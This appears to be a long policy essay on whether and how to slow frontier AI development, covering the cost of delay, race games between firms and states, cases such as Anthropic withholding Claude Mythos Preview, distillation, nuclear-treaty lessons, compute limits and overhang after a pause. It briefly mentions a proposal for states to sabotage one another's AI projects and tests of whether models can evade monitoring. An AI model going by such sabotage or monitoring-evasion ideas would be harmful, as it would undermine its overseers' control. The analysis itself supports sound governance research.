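Delaying AI could also harm the people who would benefit from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. If AI would add one percentage point to the world's yearly growth, a year's delay would make world output about 1 per cent lower in every later year, a loss of more than $1 trillion a year.

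These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients an unbuilt model would have saved. The extra deaths from air pollution after Germany closed reactors attracted far less attention than the Fukushima accident. If people blame an AI regulator for accidents but not for delay, it could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

The argument for speed is weaker if there is any real chance of a disaster that kills everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay that reduced this chance by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average, more than the 6 million lost to the delay. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero, or that a year of extra research would not reduce it, should oppose the delay. Much of the disagreement between Sacks and the employees who signed the July statement is about how large the risk is and how much a year's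 delay would reduce it, and nobody can measure either well.

Delaying stronger models would do less harm where substitutes exist. Under a limit on training stronger models, biologists could keep using today's models to search for drugs. Clinical trials would still take years, so a model that arrived a year later might delay a cure by only a few months. Delay would do the most harm for problems that only a much stronger model could solve, and those are the models Amodei and Barnett most want to slow down.

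## Does competition between firms and states rule out restraint?

A company that delays a stronger model may lose its customers to a rival, and a government that limits its own AI companies may give another country a military advantage. Each may therefore keep building even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. For this reason, the AI employees who signed the July statement did not promise to slow down by themselves. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, apply the same reasoning to full automation and expect companies that ignore it to struggle or be forced to adapt.

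Whether the argument works depends on what each side expects to gain by building and to lose by abstaining.

### A race between two players

Grace examines this with a simple game. Players A and B each own property worth 10 units and decide whether to build a weapon, which costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. If both build, neither gains anything. Grace then adds a risk that building causes a disaster that destroys both players' property. The table shows what A can expect at three levels of risk, and the same applies to B.

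| A's choice | B's choice | No risk | 50% risk of disaster | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Abstain | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Abstain | Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Abstain | Build | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If there is no risk of disaster, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. B reasons the same way, so the result is an arms race in which both build and each ends up with −1, although each would have had 0 if both had abstained.

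If disaster is certain, A does better by abstaining, whatever B does. No treaty is necessary, just as Grace points out that the whole world avoids eating sand without one.

At a 50 per cent risk, A should do whatever B does. If each expects the other to abstain, neither has a reason to build, but if each expects the other to build, both will.

If the risk of disaster is d, A gets 9 − 20d by building alone and −1 − 10d if both build. So A builds whatever B does if the risk is below 45 per cent, copies B if it is between 45 and 90 per cent, and never builds if it is higher. These thresholds depend on made-up payoffs, and human extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the price of building an AI. If each player lost 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, A would build alone only if the risk was below about 8 per cent. But A would still build if B did, up to a risk of 90 per cent,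 because B would have created the danger anyway.

That last result assumes that a second builder adds no risk. If A raised the risk from 10 per cent to more than 18 per cent by building too, A should stay out and accept losing to B.

### Why disagreement restores the race

Suppose, with the payoffs in the table, that A puts the risk at 60 per cent and B puts it at 10 per cent. B expects 7 from building alone and builds regardless of what A does. A foresees this and builds too, because its payoff is −7 if it builds and −10 if it doesn't. One optimist is therefore enough to start a race. The same thing happens if B is as worried as A but A doesn't believe that B is worried.

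In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he would do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too. People who run AI companies can easily think the same about their rivals. They may also care more than the public about who wins. Grace notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft hardly matters to most people but may matter a lot to researchers and investors.

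Even when a rival is racing, joining in can be a mistake. In one of Grace's examples, an AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. A safe AI built by the rival is worth about 95 per cent as much as one's own, because the rival is slightly more likely to waste it. If both sides race and each wins half the time, the expected result is about 0.86 × 0.975, or 84 per cent of the best possible. A player who works only on safety will lose the race. But if half of that work benefits the rival, the chance of a bad outcome falls from 14 to 7 per cent, and the expected result rises to about 0.93 × 0.95, or 88 per cent. If the rival ignores the safety research, the expected result is only 82 per cent, and racing is better.

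### How racing reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build AI and choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

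A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able it or anybody else is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε ÷ µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of ε × s × e ÷ µ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε ÷ n. The gain and the cost balance at

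s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to give the chance of disaster when µ is 1, which means that skipping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in ability.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
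| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra rivals increase the danger here because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to lose by taking risks. Enmity increases it because losing to an enemy is worse. Knowing how capable the teams are also increases it, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Among less hostile teams, however, knowing everyone's ability is safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader can see when it is far enough ahead to be careful.

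The danger falls if precautions slow teams down less. When µ is 2, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about their abilities choose complete safety.

AI companies constantly publish test scores, so they have a good idea of how they compare with their rivals. In this model, that knowledge makes them less careful. But keeping capabilities secret would make it harder for rivals to trust each other, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. The model also gives competitors no option to abstain, so it can show why they might be careless but not whether any would refuse to build.

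### Google waits for a rival

Google announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, but offered the public only limited tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's staff then asked whether the company had missed its chance. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said it had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had set off a "code red" inside the company. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA.

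Pichai gave a more flattering account in Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). He said Google had held the system back because it still gave answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent, and needed more training with human feedback. That would be restraint if Google was worried about its users, but it was also worried about its reputation. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* quotes LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, as saying that Google "thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation".

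Google was cautious because it had a very profitable search engine to protect. Its caution lasted about 18 months, until OpenAI, which had little to lose from a chatbot that made things up, showed that people would use one anyway. Critics found Google's chatbot, Bard, inaccurate and rushed, as the race model would predict.

### A model kept from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because the model's capabilities had increased so much, Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws first. In *Project Glasswing*, the page describing the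 scheme, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

Willison (2026), writing from outside the company, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He expected other models to reach similar abilities soon.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that both models far exceeded this trend. In a simulated attack on a company network, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before. OpenAI had nearly caught up, but it must have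 begun work on GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement. The short gap therefore shows how evenly matched the companies were, not how fast a rival can respond.

Anthropic ended most of the restriction itself on 9 June, after nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5's safeguards pass risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only approved users got Mythos 5, which has some of these safeguards removed. Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards, so competition may not have caused the release. But a company that is losing sales to a rival has a reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough.

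Even a nine-week delay can be useful if somebody uses the time well. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw, so software makers benefit a great deal from repairing flaws before attackers have such a model. Those repairs remain in place after the restriction ends. It is much less clear what a company could achieve in nine weeks if the danger were that nobody knew how to control the model.

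### Followers a few months behind

A leader's restraint lasts only until somebody else releases a similar model. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Open-weight models also make restraint harder to restore, because their makers cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

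Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the American lead had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). A small difference in scores can still take several months to make up, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems.

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. Moonshot chose those tests, so they probably favor its model. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese developer promised that its GLM models would match Mythos before the first quarter of 2027. That would be less than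 nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

These models are also much cheaper to use (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. If American developers held back, some of their customers could switch to Chinese models immediately. But many customers still pay much more for the best model, so a lead of a few months is evidently worth a lot.

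American companies complain that some of their rivals' progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This saves the rivals much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its outputs this way. Fable 5 passes requests that look like distillation to the weaker model, as it does with risky questions about biology.

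The effect of restraint depends partly on how much followers rely on distillation, which is hard to measure from outside. Suppose a leader stops when it is seven months ahead. Its followers catch up in seven months if they can progress just as fast without it, but they need 14 if they go at half speed without a stronger model to learn from. A company that keeps its best model private also stops others from distilling it, so restraint by the leader could slow its followers too.

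### What would make an agreement easier?

Competition lets a company acting alone hold back for only months, but the few leading companies could hold back for longer if they acted together. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so American law could in principle cover all the leading developers at once. The United States would still have to deal with developers abroad before they caught up.

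Those followers need chips from the few factories that governments could watch. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips.

Inspection matters because each party to an agreement could gain by cheating. Suppose A and B have agreed to abstain, and B has a probability q of detecting a secret project in time to build its own. With the payoffs in the first table and no risk of disaster, A can expect 9 − 10q from cheating, so the agreement holds only if B would detect at least 90 per cent of violations. If both believe that building carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster, A can expect only 3 − 7q from cheating, and detecting 43 per cent is enough. Governments that take the danger seriously can therefore rely on weaker inspections than those that dismiss it.

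### Lessons from nuclear weapons

Most governments that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme later gave it up, so military rivalry does not always prevent restraint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars generally reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has many civilian uses, but they accept that it may describe competition in military AI.

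Some nuclear agreements worked because inspectors could count the weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. AI software is easier to hide than missiles and changes quickly, and the same data centre can train a medical model one month and a military one the next. Biology has a similar problem, because a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with an enormous secret programme.

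For verifying a treaty, chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Mauricio Baker argues that if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early, they could reduce the problem of checking compliance with an AI treaty to one they have handled before. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and a model that anyone can copy has no nuclear equivalent.

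Another difference is that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. The destruction of Hiroshima also showed governments what the bomb could do, while they still disagree about how dangerous AI is. As in the game between A and B, that disagreement may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of inspection.

Threats could partly replace trust between rivals. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This would reduce the gain from building alone, but a state that misjudged its rival's progress could start a war by attacking a data centre.

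An agreement also has to look fair to the country that is behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only in the 1960s, when each could already destroy the other. China could likewise object that a freeze on AI at today's levels would preserve American dominance. It might prefer a common ceiling that both countries could reach, but then American companies would have to give up their lead.

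## Would limits on deploying AI also slow its development?

Aircraft and reactors improve mainly by being built and sold. The American ban on supersonic flight over land and Italy's ban on nuclear power still allowed engineers to design better ones, but removed much of the money and experience that would have gone into that work.

A company can improve an AI model inside its own laboratory. If development can continue without customers, a company barred from selling its strongest models could still build stronger ones, and the history of reactors and airliners is a poor guide to what such a ban would achieve. Korzekwa, writing for AI Impacts, was very unsure how much limits on deployment would hinder dangerous AI. Two difficulties are that nobody has drawn a clear line between testing a model and deploying it, and that selling safe models might give a company everything it needs to develop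 dangerous ones.

### What customers contribute

Customers pay for a lot of research. Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 easily covered its computing bill. OpenAI seems to depend more on investors. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* mentions a forecast that OpenAI, whose revenue has stagnated, will burn through $45 billion in cash. The big technology companies that invested roughly $400 billion in 2025 can also draw on profits from their older businesses.

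A ban on sales would therefore cut off revenue, but it could take years to slow development. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, enough to pay for about seven years of computing at its early 2026 rate, ignoring wages and all other expenses. That is far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars of computing the company has promised to buy. A ban would therefore threaten Anthropic's expansion long before it threatened the company's current experiments.

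In the short run, a ban on sales could even speed up development, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of how an AI company uses its chips and shows how it might divide them if it wanted to slow down.

| Use | Example company | After slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
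| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If the example company lost its customers and moved the chips that served them to capabilities research, that research would have 30 per cent more computing power. Larsen and Dean want to limit research instead, without limiting service to customers. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year, though they are not very confident in the details.

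Something similar happened at OpenAI in August 2026. The company found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and allowed staff to run it only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calculates that this rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. One week at one company is thin evidence, but such expensive chips were unlikely to stay idle for long.

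Companies also learn from customers where a model fails, and they use some of that information in training. This link between deployment and development looks weaker than the financial one, because companies can also train models without customer feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and software rewards the successful attempts. This can work without customers in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answers. A company's own staff can also provide feedback.

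A company without customers would learn much less about how its model handles a confused patient or an insurance claim. Its models might fall behind at ordinary jobs but keep improving at programming and AI research, the abilities that most worry many supporters of a slowdown. The public would also know less about these models. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes leaving customer use outside a limit on research, partly because outside access spreads information about what models can do.

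The third link is investors' confidence. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* argues that even a temporary ban makes investors doubt that a technology will be the next big thing. Venture capital can leave and return quickly, but skilled people who change careers are harder to win back. How much this would hurt AI companies depends on how long investors expect a ban to last. Investors might fund two years of research without sales if they expected the companies to sell a far better model afterwards.

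### AI that does AI research

Deployment includes a company's use of its own models, which could speed up development even without customers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, put the figure at $2,400, or about $600,000 over a working year. The computing presumably costs OpenAI less than that, but it still needs funding.

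OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for running trained models.

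When AI completes more tasks, research does not speed up by the same amount. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably would not keep pace with its measures of activity, because the work that AI does badly becomes the bottleneck. Over half of the tasks that AI completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals.

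*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. A simple formula shows how the gain shrinks. If engineering takes up a share f of the time needed for progress and becomes g times as fast, progress as a whole becomes

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ g)

times as fast. If f is 0.4 (an invented figure) and g is 1.6, the result is 1.18. Even instant engineering would raise it only to 1.67, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them. The limit would disappear only if AI also took over the choosing and found ways to learn more from each experiment.

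Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress by October, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing and greater investment in the organisation. Yet according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

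Both statements could be true. AI may help with every new model without making progress faster than its old trend, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. People who run an AI laboratory have reason to make its tools sound impressive, so the October measurements deserve more weight. Those measurements could soon be out of date, however.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its assessment did not settle the matter. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier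 labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their computing power. The company also plans to let several outside organisations verify its figures.

### Chips or ideas?

If a ban on sales stopped an AI company from buying more chips, its progress would depend on using its existing chips better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests that a company could make a lot of progress this way. He writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many in three months.

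But Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. A limit of 10²⁶ operations on each training run would have permitted most of the year's Claude models, but a limit on all the computing Anthropic used for research might have delayed the discoveries behind them.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous forum user called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had written about most models, so the largest and most capable ones may have needed more computing. That would leave some room for a limit on the size of training runs, at least until algorithms improve further.

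In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki had already said he hoped the industry would slow down.

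Kaplan objects to limiting pretraining loss alone because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing that loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It could also have encouraged companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Kaplan would instead combine a score for finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

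Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while improvement on capability measures sped up much less. Researchers disagree about what this gap means, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring faster progress from any single measure.

Progress with a fixed number of chips might also be slower than past progress suggests, because some new algorithms help only in very large training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example in which a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that could not add chips would miss much of that benefit. Davidson nevertheless expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress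 every few months, and their training runs do not grow much in that time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* leaves open whether algorithms would have improved as quickly without the boom in data centres.

Limits on selling AI would probably slow its development eventually, by slowing growth in the number of chips, but they would work later and less reliably than limits on reactors did. A limit on research computing would have a more direct effect. Even that limit might weaken if AI learned to do most research, since a fixed number of chips could then support many more good ideas.

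### Would a pause lead to a jump?

Some people who worry about AI safety oppose a pause because chips and ideas would accumulate while it lasted, creating stored potential called an overhang. When the pause ended, companies could use them all at once, and capabilities would jump, leaving researchers little time to study the new models and society little time to adapt.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause allows. Suppose each year the number of chips available for the largest training run doubles, and better algorithms triple what each chip can achieve. (Both rates are invented.) The table shows how much effective computing, chips multiplied by efficiency, would be available after a two-year pause.

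| What stops for two years | What continues | Jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of new models | Training, research, chip building | 36-fold for customers, none in the laboratory |
| Training of stronger models | Research, chip building | 36-fold |
| Training and research | Chip building | 4-fold |
| Training and research | Chip building, at 20% growth a year | 1.4-fold |

After a 36-fold jump, the models would be no stronger than if nobody had paused, but the change would be sudden. A ban on sales alone would expose the public to that sudden change without giving researchers more time to work on controlling the models, since new ones would still reach them at the usual pace.

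AI Impacts looked for such jumps in other technologies. The reviewer examined several hundred graphs of progress, drawn from a database with 135 entries and 21 case studies of sudden change. The reviewer was looking for cases where something external interrupted a steady trend and rapid growth then brought progress back to that trend.

Only the land speed record came close to returning to its old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engineers continued to improve engines and developed the jet. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, almost reaching the old trend, before progress paused again. Few people had spent much money on the record. If the technology had been more valuable, people might have used jet engines sooner and avoided the gap.

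Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by fast ones, but for a technical reason, which was that engineers had exhausted one design and needed another. America's prohibition of alcohol, from 1920 to 1933, was a closer match for an AI pause, because brewing and distilling continued abroad and industry in general improved. The reviewer could not find good figures for production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

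The American navy between the world wars came up as another possible case of overhang in a discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* on the LessWrong forum. The reviewer replied that other great powers' navies did not show the same pattern, and that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After the 1970s pause on experiments with spliced DNA, for example, the rules stayed stricter than before. Investors and skilled workers may have left. The banned technology may also have been a major source of demand for its inputs, as AI is for advanced chips, so those inputs improve more slowly without it.

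The review is good evidence against treating a jump as the normal result of a pause, but it contains few close parallels to AI. Most technologies have never been paused by law and then fully released, so there were few cases in which a jump could have followed. Many of the graphs also had no clear trend to return to. A new algorithm can improve the use of existing chips within weeks, while a shipyard or reactor builder has to train workers and find suppliers again after a pause. If AI companies kept their researchers and data centres during a pause, they could catch up much faster than the nuclear industry.

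If companies could still sell existing models during a pause, they would stay solvent and chip factories would stay busy, which would make a jump more likely when the pause ended. Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit in steps, so that companies could use their accumulated computing power only gradually.
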